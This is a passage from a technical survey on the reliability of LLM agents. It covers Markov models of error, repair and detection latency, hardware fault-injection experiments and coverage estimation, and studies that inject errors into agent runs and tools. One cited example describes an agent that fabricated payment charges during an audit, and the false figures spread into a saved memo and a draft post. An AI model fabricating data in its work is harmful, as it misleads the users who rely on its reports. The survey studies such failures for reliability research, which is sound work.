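Since the horizon depends only on the product q(1 − c), one cannot tell from success rates at different task lengths whether an agent is reliable because it makes few errors or because it repairs most of them. An agent that makes an error at 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors has about the same horizon as one that makes an error at 0.1% of steps and repairs none. A better detector could help the second agent much more, but finding this out would require examining the steps within the runs.

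The result changes if no error is ever final. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model a series of steps in which each step works on the output of the previous one. A step makes a new error with probability g, and if its input is already wrong, a check catches this with probability ρ. After many steps, the share of wrong outputs settles at

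g/(g + ρ − gρ)

With g = 0.03 and ρ = 0.25, the share of wrong outputs settles at 11%. Without checks it rises to 100%. Even a perfect check leaves 3% of outputs wrong, because it examines only the input and can't catch an error made in the same step. Once the share has settled, longer runs are no less reliable in this model, whereas a run in the three-state chain is certain to fail eventually if b is above zero.

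Anand and Singh also let the check deteriorate without the agent knowing, as when a test runner breaks but still reports success. With their parameters, which are all invented, the share of wrong outputs rises from 3.3% to 9.3% if ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The agent has to infer the breakdown from indirect signs, so the check's own failure also has a detection latency. In their simulations, this latency averaged five steps when a broken check gave a warning sign at 30% of steps, and one step when it gave one at 99%.

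### Repair that gets harder with age

To let the chance of repair depend on an error's age, one can split the contaminated state by age and give each age a its own chances of repair and failure, r_a and b_a. An error reaches a given age only if neither repair nor failure came earlier, so the coverage is

c = r₁ + (1 − r₁ − b₁)r₂ + (1 − r₁ − b₁)(1 − r₂ − b₂)r₃ + …

If an error stays open for m steps on average, each cycle of clean and contaminated steps lasts 1/q + m steps. A run goes through 1/(1 − c) cycles on average, which gives a mean life of

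T₀ = (1/q + m)/(1 − c)

Suppose r starts at 0.25 and falls by 10% with each step, while q and b stay at 0.03 and 0.05. Coverage then drops from 0.83 to 0.77, and the mean life falls from 220 steps to about 160.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, provide evidence that repair gets harder the later it starts. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents that operate a desktop computer, and identified the action that caused each failure. They then replayed each run up to that action, or to a point up to 25 steps beyond it, and let the same agent continue without any hint that something was wrong. The table gives the share of attempts in which the three strongest agents completed the task.

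| Steps since the error | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 29% | 17% |
| 5 | 25% | 26% | 13% |
| 10 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 15 | 14% | 19% | 9% |
| 20 | 0% | 18% | 6% |
| 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each column would be roughly constant if an error's age did not matter. The variation is not just due to easy errors being repaired first, because all of these errors came from runs that had failed to repair them. But only runs that continued for 25 steps after the error could supply a starting point at that age, so the tasks differ somewhat from row to row.

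The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so after 25 steps the screenshot from the moment of the error was gone. Hu and colleagues attribute the zeros in the last row to this loss. But the samples are small, as the published percentages imply only seven attempts at 25 steps for Claude Opus 4.8 and ten for Kimi-K3. If Claude's true success rate had still been 18%, there would have been about a one-in-four chance of all seven attempts failing. The gradual decline in all three columns is better supported than the sudden drop at the end.

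If there is a sudden drop, its effect depends on how fast the agent normally repairs its errors. Suppose that repair has a constant chance r up to age w and is impossible afterwards. Coverage is then

c = [r/(r + b)] × (1 − (1 − r − b)^w)

With w = 20, the limit makes almost no difference when r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, because nearly every error has been repaired or has ended the run before the limit is reached. When r = 0.03 and b = 0.01, the limit lowers coverage from 0.75 to 0.42. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested seem closer to this slower case. In the minority of runs where an agent noticed its error, it took between 9 and 42 steps on average to do so, depending on the model.

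Noticing an error is also only part of repairing it. Telling the agents that an error existed helped about a third as much as also telling them where it was. A better detector might therefore raise r only a little if it reports errors without locating them.

### Geometric delays, fixed delays and deadlines

A constant chance of repair at each step gives a geometric delay, the discrete version of the exponential delays in earlier sections. Checking at set intervals gives more regular delays. The table compares geometric and fixed delays in two cases. In the first, each step with an open error has a 5% chance of ending the run. In the second, every error becomes irreparable after exactly 20 steps. An error has 20 steps on average before lock-in in both cases.

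| Mean delay (steps) | Geometric delay, 5% risk per step | Fixed delay, 5% risk per step | Geometric delay, 20-step deadline | Fixed delay, 20-step deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0 |

As in the continuous case, the distribution of delays hardly matters under a steady risk if delays are short, but it matters substantially with a mean delay of 20 steps. If an agent makes an error at 0.1% of steps, half of its runs survive about 1,350 steps under the steady risk with geometric delays and 1,080 with fixed ones. With the deadline, half survive about 1,930 steps if delays are geometric, and no runs fail if delays are fixed.

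### Three costs of delay

The table covers only lost runs. Even when the agent repairs an error successfully, it has to redo whatever it built on the error. If it returns to the point of the error and repeats everything since, each error adds about D steps, and a run takes about 1 + qE[D] times as many steps as it would without errors. For q = 0.01 and a mean delay of 20 steps, that is 20% more steps. The formula depends only on the mean delay, so fixed and geometric delays with the same mean give the same result.

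The repeated steps can contain new errors, which matters when errors are frequent. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of steps. If it checks its work every four steps and redoes any block that contains an error, it needs an average of 1.2 attempts per block. With blocks of 16 steps, it needs 2.3.

Zhao and colleagues analyse errors that leave no later sign, so the agent can never go back and correct them. It must get every step right the first time, for instance by sampling several answers and taking the most common one. They prove that the number of samples per step must grow with the logarithm of the run's length. To keep the chance of failure over the whole run at 1%, a 10,000-step run needs about 1.5 times as many samples per step as a 100-step run. A perfect check at every step removes the need for these extra samples.

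The third problem with late detection is that the agent builds further errors on the first. In an example from Hu and colleagues, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges at step 14. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post. Correcting the post would have left the memo wrong. In 67% of attempts where an error had spread to a second application, the agents failed to return to the application where it began.

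Suppose that each wrong item has a 4% chance per step of producing another. Starting from one wrong item, there are 2.2 on average after a fixed delay of 20 steps. After a geometric delay with the same mean there are 4.3, because errors multiply many times during a few very long delays. Above a chance of about 5.3% per step, the average for geometric delays would be infinite if runs had no end. Variable delays therefore produce more wrong items than fixed delays with the same mean, although they lead to fewer lost runs when the risk of losing a run is constant per step.

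It is unclear how much the speed of recovery matters when an agent does recover. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares 2,230 runs in which an agent operating a graphical interface left the correct path. Runs that returned in time had a success rate about ten percentage points higher than similar runs that did not. Among runs that returned, a faster return had no clear further benefit. This fits the horizon rule, in which delay matters only through its effect on coverage. However, the comparison cannot rule out that harder errors both take longer to repair and are less likely to be repaired.

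The same data cast doubt on the model's assumption that repair returns a run to an error-free state. Of 1,301 runs that returned to the path after every observed departure, only 408 (31%) completed the task. Some of the failed runs may have failed for unrelated reasons, but others may have returned to the right screen while the underlying data was wrong.

### Loud and silent errors in tool calls

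*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* splits the contaminated state by error type instead of error age. Its model has one poisoned state for syntax errors, such as malformed tool calls, and another for silent semantic errors, such as valid calls to the wrong tool. Their recovery rates are r_syn and r_sem, and one would expect r_syn to be much higher.

A poisoned run does not stop in this model, but its calls are less likely to be correct. If a call in a clean context is correct with probability p, a call in a poisoned context is correct with probability p(1 − π), where π is the severity of the poisoning. When a share x of runs is poisoned, the overall chance of a correct call is

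g = p(1 − πx)

The relative loss is πx, and x depends on how often runs recover. A loss of 30% could mean that 30% of runs are poisoned and always wrong, or that 60% are poisoned and half as accurate as clean ones. Overall accuracy at a single step is not enough to distinguish severe errors that agents often repair from mild errors that they seldom repair.

The researchers tried to separate the two by fitting the model to tasks of up to eight linked calls. At a depth of six calls, the two models with the most data lost about 68% of their clean-context accuracy to their own earlier mistakes. The fit gave severities of 0.92 and 0.73. Counting the calls directly gave a severity of exactly 1, because none of the 869 calls in a poisoned context was correct. None of the 580 poisoned calls that had a successor led back to the correct path.

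The scoring rule determined both results in advance. It compared each call with a single reference sequence, whose later values depended on constants hidden inside the tools. After a wrong call, an agent could not work out the reference values and had only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching one. An agent that tried to correct itself 20% of the time would therefore have produced the same data as one that never tried. The standard checks on the fitting procedure found no problem because they test whether the calculation has converged, not whether the data can distinguish these two agents.

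The researchers then rescored the saved outputs, counting a call as correct if it continued properly from whatever value the agent had. Severity fell to 0.15 for one model and 0.32 for the other, with wide uncertainty ranges. Most of the apparent damage had come from the agent being unable to return to the reference path, not from poorer decisions. The new scoring makes severity measurable but still gives the agent no way back to that path, so the recovery rates are still unknown.

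The experiment also did not measure the difference between loud and silent errors. All 389 errors in clean contexts were wrong choices of tool, which run silently, so there were no syntax errors from which to estimate r_syn. The models were small and the tasks artificial. Testing this difference would require tasks in which agents make both kinds of error and can undo them.

### Where the Markov assumption is doubtful

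In the three-state chain, the hazard of failure can rise during a run even when q, r and b are constant, so a rising hazard doesn't by itself show that they vary. A run that starts clean cannot fail at its first step because it must acquire an error first. With q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the hazard starts at zero and levels off at about 0.005 per step, once about 9% of surviving runs are contaminated.

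Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on artificial tasks and found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but also found that agents rarely recovered from an error. If runs keep producing wrong steps after their first error, average accuracy falls as more runs reach that state, even if the chance of a first error is the same at every step.

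Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Easier tasks make up a growing share of the surviving runs, so the average hazard falls even if the hazard within each task is constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ enough in difficulty, constant or rising hazards within each task can produce the same curves of success against task length that some researchers had taken as evidence that hazards fall during a task.

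Zhao's experiments provide more direct evidence against a constant q. In one, the model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of 24 or 48 simple arithmetic steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued. Over those steps, the average error rate was about 0.6% per step in the short task and 1.4% in the long one. Measuring q on the short task and applying the horizon rule would therefore overestimate the horizon by a factor of about 2.4. In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so q depends on the contents of the agent's context as well as on whether the run is clean.

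The assumption that repair time is geometric is also doubtful. *When to Intervene?* (2026) finds that agents that recover from an error usually recognise it after about one step, but that the time from recognition to repair varies much more and is sometimes very long. A single contaminated state cannot represent both stages, so a natural first extension would be to use separate states for "error present" and "error recognised". A semi-Markov model could give the second state a long-tailed repair time.

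Dependence can also carry over from one task to the next. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) represents this with a hidden state that changes gradually over a conversation and warns that treating tasks as independent can make reliability estimates too confident.

Checking only the times at which runs finish may not reveal these problems. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* applies two tests to a fitted chain. One compares predicted and observed times to success, and the other checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the prediction of the next. On 15 sets of simulated runs in which the previous state did matter, the chain passed the timing test every time but failed the memory test every time. A chain can therefore predict finishing times well and still be wrong about how an error's history affects its repair. The tests have so far used only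 simulated runs, so they do not show whether real agents meet the Markov assumption.

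## Fault-injection experiments on computers

The models in the earlier sections need values for coverage and detection latency. These are hard to measure on a computer in normal service, where faults are rare and a latent error leaves no record of when it began. Fault injection avoids both problems and allows thousands of trials in a few months.

### How an injection experiment works

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in terms of four sets: the faults to inject, the computer's activity during the test, the readouts that record what happens, and the measures calculated from them. For each trial, the experimenter picks a fault and an activity at random, ideally with the frequencies expected in service, then injects the fault and records events until a fixed cut-off time.

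Suppose the experimenter holds one pin of a chip at zero volts. The fault stays dormant for 40 milliseconds, until the pin should first carry a one and its zero produces an error. A checking circuit detects the error 5 milliseconds later, which is the detection latency. Finally, the experimenter records whether the system recovers.

Some injected faults never cause an error, so they don't test the recovery mechanism. Some errors go undetected but seem to do no harm. An unobserved mechanism may have removed them, or they may still be latent when the trial ends. Arlat and colleagues point out that engineers who draw a model before running any experiments may leave out both possibilities.

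Engineers also use fault injection to debug recovery mechanisms. Any fault that exposes a bug is useful for this, however unlikely it is in service. Estimating coverage is more demanding because the injected faults have to be representative of the faults that occur in service.

### Latent faults in a flight computer

Bavuso describes a NASA pilot study that tested the prevailing belief of the 1970s that most hardware faults cause catastrophic computing errors. The researchers simulated a very simple computer down to its logic gates, the elementary circuits that combine ones and zeros. They fixed one randomly chosen gate input or output at zero or one, ran one of six short programs, and checked whether the output was wrong. The share of faults that produced a wrong output ranged from 36% for a program that copied numbers to 59% for one that did a repetitive calculation.

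*Measurement of Fault Latency in a Digital Avionic Mini Processor* (McGough and Swern, 1981) repeated the study with an emulation of the Bendix BDX-930, a real flight computer also used in SIFT. It compared faults at gates inside the chips with faults at the chips' pins. The table gives the share of faults that had caused no wrong output after eight runs of a program.

| Program | Faults at gates | Faults at pins |
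|---|---|---|
| Copying numbers | 61.7% | 35.5% |
| Adding and subtracting | 59.5% | 32.3% |
| Fibonacci sequence | 58.2% | 28% |

The copying program exposed 29.9% of gate faults on its first run and only another 8.4% on the next seven. If every fault had a 30% chance of exposure on each run, only about 6% would have stayed hidden after eight runs, but about 62% did. A memoryless model with a single detection rate therefore fits these results badly. In the pilot study, latency depended mainly on which instructions a program used and how often, so the later runs may have exposed few new faults because they exercised much the same circuits as the first. A voting system could accumulate several hidden faults this way, which could then produce errors together when its software switches to a different task.

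McGough and Swern also tested a program written to find faults. It had 241 subtests, took three milliseconds to run, and was supposed to cover at least 95% of faults. It detected 97.9% of pin faults but only 86.5% of gate faults, so it was more than six times as likely to miss a gate fault as a pin fault. With 200 pin faults and 300 gate faults injected, the difference is too large to be due to chance. Only 46 of the subtests detected any faults.

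The difficulty arose partly because many injected faults could never affect any program, for instance because they were on an unused output. Suppose 10% of faults are harmless in this sense and a test detects 95% of the rest. Measured coverage is then 85.5% if the harmless faults count as misses and 95.5% if they count as detected. Leaving them out gives the correct figure, 95%, but McGough and Swern found them extremely difficult to identify.

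### The Delta-4 experiments

Delta-4 was a European project to build a fault-tolerant system from networked computers. Its prototype had four nodes, each with a host computer and a controller that connected it to the network. The controller checked itself for errors and was supposed to disconnect its node if it found one. The controllers also ran an atomic multicast protocol, which delivers each message to all the intended nodes or to none, and in a consistent order.

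Arlat and colleagues injected faults into the controller of one node. Their tool, MESSALINE, forced up to three pins at a time, from among 86 chips, to zero or one. Most of the faults were intermittent, and the rest were transient or permanent. The team ran almost 20,000 trials of about five minutes each while the nodes exchanged two types of traffic at varying intensities. Sensors measuring electric current showed that 93% of the injected faults caused errors.

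The readouts recorded whether the faulty controller disconnected its node and whether the protocol kept working correctly on the other three nodes. In some trials, the fault also caused healthy nodes to disconnect. The table gives the results for three versions of the system, as shares of the trials in which the fault caused an error.

| Controller and protocol version | Tolerated | One healthy node lost | Two healthy nodes lost | Three healthy nodes lost |
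|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited self-checking, version 2 | 85.02% | 8.73% | 2.80% | 3.45% |
| Limited self-checking, version 2.3 | 90.32% | 7.79% | 1.05% | 0.84% |
| Duplicated self-checking, version 2.5 | 99.55% | 0.32% | 0% | 0.12% |

The last row comes from 4,019 trials, in which the system failed to tolerate 18 faults. The 95% confidence limits on its coverage are 99.34% and 99.70%. Most of the improvement came from the duplicated hardware in the new controller, since partial tests of protocol version 2.5 on the old controller showed no significant change from version 2.3. The earlier trials had also helped the engineers debug the protocol.

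The team then put these results into a Markov chain whose states are "four nodes working", "three working", "two working" and "failed". A tolerated fault removes one node, while an untolerated fault removes several at once and can take the system straight to failure. Each node fails at rate λ, and the analysts assumed that 10% of these failures occur in the controller. If repair is fast, nearly all system failures come from a single untolerated controller fault, at a rate of about

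4λ × 0.1 × (share of controller faults that are fatal)

In the optimistic version of the model, the system survives the loss of one healthy node along with the faulty one, so only the outcomes in the last two columns of the table count as fatal. In the pessimistic version, losing any healthy node is fatal. For the best system, the mean time to failure is about 2,000 times that of a single node under the optimistic assumption and 500 times under the pessimistic one. By the same formula, the ratios for the older controller with protocol version 2.3 are only about 130 and 26.

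The optimistic gain of 2,000 depends on five fatal trials, and its confidence limits are 800 and 4,000. It also depends on the assumption, which the experiment did not test, that the system covers every fault in the host computers because they vote on their results. If 0.1% of host faults were fatal, the gain would drop to about 240.

The model treats detection and recovery as instantaneous, although the experiment measured dormancy and latency. As in the earlier models of near-coincident faults, delay lowers coverage by about the rate of interfering faults multiplied by the mean handling time. With three other nodes that each fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour, a delay of five minutes, the length of a whole trial, would lower coverage by only 0.000025. The untolerated faults lower it by 0.0045, 180 times as much, so the speed of detection and recovery hardly mattered for the errors that this system detected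 within a trial.

### Errors that outlast the experiment

An error still undetected at the cut-off might be detected later or never. Arlat and colleagues count it as uncovered, which makes the coverage estimate pessimistic. They suggest also counting as uncovered any errors that seemed to be tolerated without detection, since some may be latent and could still cause a failure.

Latency is harder to estimate. Suppose that 100 errors occur, 90 are detected after two seconds on average, and ten are still undetected after 60 seconds. Arlat and colleagues consider three ways to calculate the mean:

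- **Detected errors only.** The mean is two seconds.
- **Cut-off time for the others.** Counting each undetected error as 60 seconds gives 780 seconds for 100 errors, or 7.8 seconds each.
- **Total time per detection.** Dividing the 780 seconds by the 90 detections gives 8.7 seconds.

The last method gave the right repair rate in the section on semi-Markov models, but it assumes that every error has the same constant chance of detection per unit time. That is implausible here, because if detection times were exponential with a mean of 8.7 seconds, the chance of an error lasting 60 seconds would be about one in a thousand rather than one in ten. Arlat and colleagues acknowledge that the first method is optimistic, but they use it because some errors may never be detected, in which case the bias of the other two methods is unclear.

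Bavuso describes a model in which a share P₀ of faults is detectable, with exponentially distributed detection times, and the rest are never detected. Fitting P₀ and the detection rate to the observed times gives an estimate of how many faults still undetected at the end of the test would probably have been found in a longer one. In the example, nearly all detectable errors would have been found within 60 seconds, so P₀ is about 0.9 and the mean latency of detectable errors is about two seconds. However, only a longer experiment can distinguish undetectable errors from a few detectable ones with very long delays.

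### Weighting the results

Coverage is an average over all faults, weighted by how often each one occurs. An experimenter who injects every kind of fault equally often will usually get a different average.

In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) show how large the error in coverage can be when every trial counts equally. They simulated single bit flips in the memory of small test programs. A flip has the same effect at any moment between when a value is written and when it is next read, so one trial can represent the whole interval. The chance of a flip is proportional to the length of the interval, so each trial must be weighted by that length. Without these weights, the calculated coverage of one program was 53.8% instead of the correct 87.1%. Across four program versions, the unweighted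 figures were 9 to 33 percentage points too low.

Comparing two programs by their coverage can mislead even when the figures are correct. Schirmeier and colleagues added four instructions that do nothing to the start of an eight-instruction program, and its coverage rose from 62.5% to 75%. The longer running time gave bits more chances to flip harmlessly, while the number of harmful flips stayed the same.

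The same thing happened with a real protection method, which used checksums and duplicate data. It raised one program's coverage from 87.1% to 98.8%, but the protected program ran 32 times as long and used nearly twice as much memory. The program therefore had about 60 times as many chances for a bit to flip, and its expected number of failures per run rose almost sixfold. Schirmeier and colleagues conclude that researchers should compare expected numbers of failures instead of coverage. The equivalent precaution in the Markov models is to update the fault rate λ whenever a design change alters c, since uncovered faults occur at rate λ(1 − c).

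One way to get the weights right is to draw faults at their natural frequencies. McGough and Swern did this by making each fault's chance of selection proportional to its estimated failure rate. The alternative is stratified sampling, in which the experimenter divides the faults into classes, or strata, tests each class separately, and combines the results:

ĉ = w₁ĉ₁ + w₂ĉ₂ + …

Here ĉᵢ is the measured coverage of class i and wᵢ is that class's share of real faults. Suppose that 95% of faults occur in memory and 5% in control circuits, and that 1,000 injections into each give coverages of 99.8% and 88%. The unweighted average is 93.9%, but the stratified estimate is 99.2%.

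Stratification can also make an estimate more precise. The variance of the stratified estimate is the sum of wᵢ²cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)/nᵢ over the classes, where nᵢ is the number of injections into class i. In the example, 2,000 stratified injections give as precise an estimate as about 3,800 injections drawn at natural frequencies, because they include far more of the control faults that the system often misses. This gain is useful only if the weights are accurate. If control circuits really accounted for 10% of faults, the true coverage would be 98.6%, and the share of missed faults would be 1.7 times the estimate.

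### The number of injections

If the true coverage is c, the chance that n independent, representative trials contain no misses is cⁿ. If no misses occur, the 95% lower confidence bound on coverage is the value of c for which cⁿ = 0.05, which is about 1 − 3/n. The table shows how many trials each bound requires and how long they would take on one test system at five minutes each, as for Delta-4.

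| Coverage to demonstrate | Trials without a miss | Time on one test system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 1 day |
| 0.999 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 0.9999 | 30,000 | 3½ months |
| 0.999998 | 1.5 million | 14 years |

Demonstrating a coverage of 0.9999 takes 30,000 trials if no fault is missed and about 47,000 if one is. Only faults that cause errors count as trials, so if 7% of injected faults have no effect, 30,000 trials require about 32,000 injections.

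Stratified samples need more care. A common shortcut assumes that the coverage estimate is normally distributed and calculates its margin of error from the observed misses. If there are no misses, the margin is zero and the lower bound on coverage is 100%, however few trials were run. *On stratified sampling for high coverage estimations* (Powell, Cukier and Arlat, 1996) addresses high coverage, and *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Arlat, 1999) examines when the normal approximation is valid and develops alternatives.

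One alternative is to use a confidence region, the set of combinations of class coverages that are compatible with the data. The lower bound on overall coverage is the lowest weighted average in that region. Cukier and colleagues compare three ways to define the region and find that the only computationally practical one is often more conservative than the others. A safe bound can be loose. For example, if two classes each account for half of all faults, one can bound each class separately so that both bounds hold together with 95% confidence. With 15,000 trials per class and no misses, the resulting lower bound on overall coverage is only 0.99975, whereas 30,000 trials drawn from all faults, also with no misses, would give 0.9999 at the same confidence.

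Cukier and colleagues also use Bayesian methods, which start from a probability distribution for the coverage of each class and update it with the results. The distribution of the weighted average has no simple form, so they calculate its moments, such as its mean and variance, and fit a standard type of curve to them.

Other researchers have tried to get more information from each trial. *A variance-reduction technique via fault-expansion for fault-coverage estimation* (Smith, Johnson and colleagues, 1997) expands each injected fault into a set of faults that must have the same outcome, so that one trial counts for all of them. *Using multi-stage and stratified sampling for inferring fault-coverage probabilities* (Constantinescu, 1995) combines stratification with sampling in stages, which could mean choosing a chip first and then a pin on it. These methods reduce the effort needed to demonstrate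 high coverage, but a larger sample doesn't correct the bias from injecting unrepresentative faults.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

The NASA self-test missed a far larger share of faults at gates than at pins. The Delta-4 team injected faults at pins, so its coverage figures may be too high if real faults usually begin inside chips. A sixfold increase in fatal faults, similar to the difference between pins and gates in the NASA self-test, would reduce the optimistic gain from 2,000 to about 300.

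Gate faults may not be realistic either. McGough and Swern had little or no data on how complex chips fail, so they assumed that every fault leaves a gate input or output stuck at zero or one, and spread each chip's failure rate equally over its gates. They acknowledged that this was conjecture. The Stanford doctoral thesis *Computer systems* describes injecting temporary faults into a simple fault-tolerant system built from catalogue parts. Some conventional recovery mechanisms proved inadequate against temporary faults that do not fit the stuck-at model, a weakness that an experiment restricted to stuck-at faults would have missed.

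One reply is to produce the faults with their real physical cause. *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Strigini, 2010) considers a computer exposed to cosmic rays. An experimenter can use stronger radiation with the same mix of particles and the same distribution over the machine. Faults then arrive faster, but there is no reason to expect the proportion covered to change. The main exception is when the radiation is so intense that a second fault often arrives during recovery from the first. The experimenter can check for this by comparing the fault rate with the recovery time.

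An engineer may not need to know the exact mix of fault classes, because overall coverage cannot be lower than the coverage of the worst class. This bound holds even if the estimated mix is wrong, but it may not hold if nobody thought to inject some class of fault or if the faults within a class change. Field records of hardware can help with both problems.

Software faults are a harder case. Popov and Strigini analyse a main program and a checker that raises an alarm when the program's output is wrong. The checker's coverage depends on which wrong outputs the program produces, and therefore on the program's bugs and inputs. In principle, a change in either can move coverage to any value between 0 and 1.

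Suppose an accounting program's real bugs produce plausible but wrong totals, and its checker detects only crashes and impossible values. An experimenter who injects common coding mistakes might measure a coverage of 95%, because most of those mistakes crash the program, even though the checker detects almost none of the real errors. Fixing a bug can even do harm if the fix replaces a fault that the checker detects with one it doesn't.

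Testing each type of input separately can still give the wrong coverage if the experimenter weights the results by how common the inputs are. Suppose half of all requests are simple and half are complex. The program fails on one simple request in 10,000 and one complex request in 100, and the checker detects 99% of the simple failures but only 50% of the complex ones. Weighting by requests gives a coverage of 74.5%. The true figure is 50.5%, because nearly all failures occur on complex requests.

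Popov and Strigini are especially sceptical of benchmarks that inject the same set of software faults into competing products and rank the products by how well they tolerate them. Each product has its own real bugs, which may not resemble the injected ones, so the best product could rank last. They still consider injection useful for debugging, and think an assessor could reasonably reject a product that fails to tolerate a basic set of faults. Neither use treats the measured coverage as a prediction of how the product will handle its own bugs. The same doubt applies to errors that researchers plant in an agent's run, which may be easier or harder to notice than the agent's own mistakes.

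## Experiments that inject errors into agent runs

Records of ordinary agent runs show that errors and failures occur together, but not how much of the failure the errors caused. Hard tasks produce more of both, so runs with errors would succeed less often even if the errors did no harm. Researchers can isolate an error's effect by injecting the error themselves. If they choose at random which runs receive it, the two groups are otherwise alike on average, so any difference beyond chance comes from the error. Running each task both with and without the error serves the same purpose. As in hardware experiments, the researchers also know exactly when the error began.

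Wang and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding limit of their study of failed runs. They judged from each record which checks would have caught the error, but testing whether a check would have prevented the failure requires running the agents again with the check in place.

### Wrong answers in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with an artificial history in which a chosen share of answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if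 that total was wrong, so one planted error did not automatically make all later answers wrong.

With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better but were no less sensitive to the errors.

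The three-state chain leaves out self-conditioning, in which a contaminated run acquires new errors faster than a clean one. This adds to the harm of late detection. For example, if an uncorrected error raised the chance of a new error from 1% to 3% per step, leaving it in place for 20 steps would add about 0.4 errors. The real effect of one error may be smaller, because the experiment varied the share of wrong answers across the whole history, and a 10% error rate at turn 100 means about ten wrong answers.

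Removing earlier turns from the model's context reduced the effect, but asking the model to verify its answers did not eliminate it. A repair may therefore be incomplete if it corrects the current total but leaves the old mistakes in the context.

Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This result covers only one model family. Sinha and colleagues also tested newer reasoning models, including GPT-5, which could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. These scores do not show whether the models are immune to self-conditioning, because a single-turn test has no earlier answers to corrupt. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tests the Qwen3 models again and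 compares injected text with irrelevant text to separate the effect of the content from that of a longer prompt.

### Faulty tools

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in an agent's tools instead of its history. The 24 tasks used simulated environments such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. The six models were the reasoning and standard versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In 1,920 trials, software between the agent and its tools either injected one fault or left the run unchanged. Some faults produced an explicit error message. Others changed a result but kept its format, for instance by altering a number by 20–60% or dropping an item from a list.

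A language model then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model was not told whether there was a fault. It agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both assessed.

| Injected fault | Agent reported a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 63% | 0 |
| Timeout | 92% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Tool unavailable | 91% | 40% | 1.5 |
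| Renamed parameter | 91% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Plausible wrong value | 59% | 60% | 0.6 |

The agents reported a problem in 27% of trials in which nothing was wrong. Assuming the same false-alarm rate in the other trials, the wrong value itself prompted a report in only about 44% of cases, compared with 88% for explicit errors. The experiment on linked tool calls, described in the section on Markov models of agents, could not measure this difference between loud and silent errors. These rates cover only detection, not recovery.

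The most reliable comparison is between timeouts and wrong values, which typically occurred at the same point in a run. The other two faults could occur only if the agent called a particular tool. The agent never did so in more than a quarter of those trials, which Kraishan excluded. The agents' choices therefore determined which trials remained, partly undoing the benefit of assigning the faults.

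The experiment also provides little information about latency, because the judge saw only what the agent wrote immediately after the faulty result. An agent that noticed the problem three steps later was counted as having missed it, as was an agent that noticed but wrote nothing about it.

Wrong values hardly changed the final state, but they may still do harm. Agents often read a value only to report it to the user, and a wrong report leaves the files and bookings in the simulation unchanged. The final state is also a noisy measure, since two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63% of the time.

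Reasoning models reported problems nine percentage points less often than the standard versions but changed their next action ten points more often. Their recovery rate was about the same. Reasoning therefore did not protect agents from faulty tools, although it had protected the Qwen3 models from their own wrong answers. Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check whether each result was what they expected, but this made no clear difference. They reported 61% of wrong values without the instruction and 60% with it. The earlier *Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024) found that a short warning did improve detection, but its models only had to judge a single output on request. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when the agent is also following a plan.

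Whether noticing a fault leads to recovery is harder to establish. Agents recovered about equally often when they noticed the fault (55.6% of trials) and when they did not (55.7%), but these rates are misleading because wrong values were the hardest faults to notice and among the easiest to survive. Among faults of the same type, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also adjusted for the model, the odds were 1.3 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance. The experimenter controlled which fault occurred but not whether the agent noticed it, so the evidence that noticing helps has the same weakness as evidence from logs.

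Training may improve recovery. In PALADIN (2025), Vuddanti and colleagues trained agents on runs with injected execution errors and raised the recovery rate from 24% to 90%. It is less clear that such training would help when a wrong value looks plausible.

### Correcting the same error sooner or later

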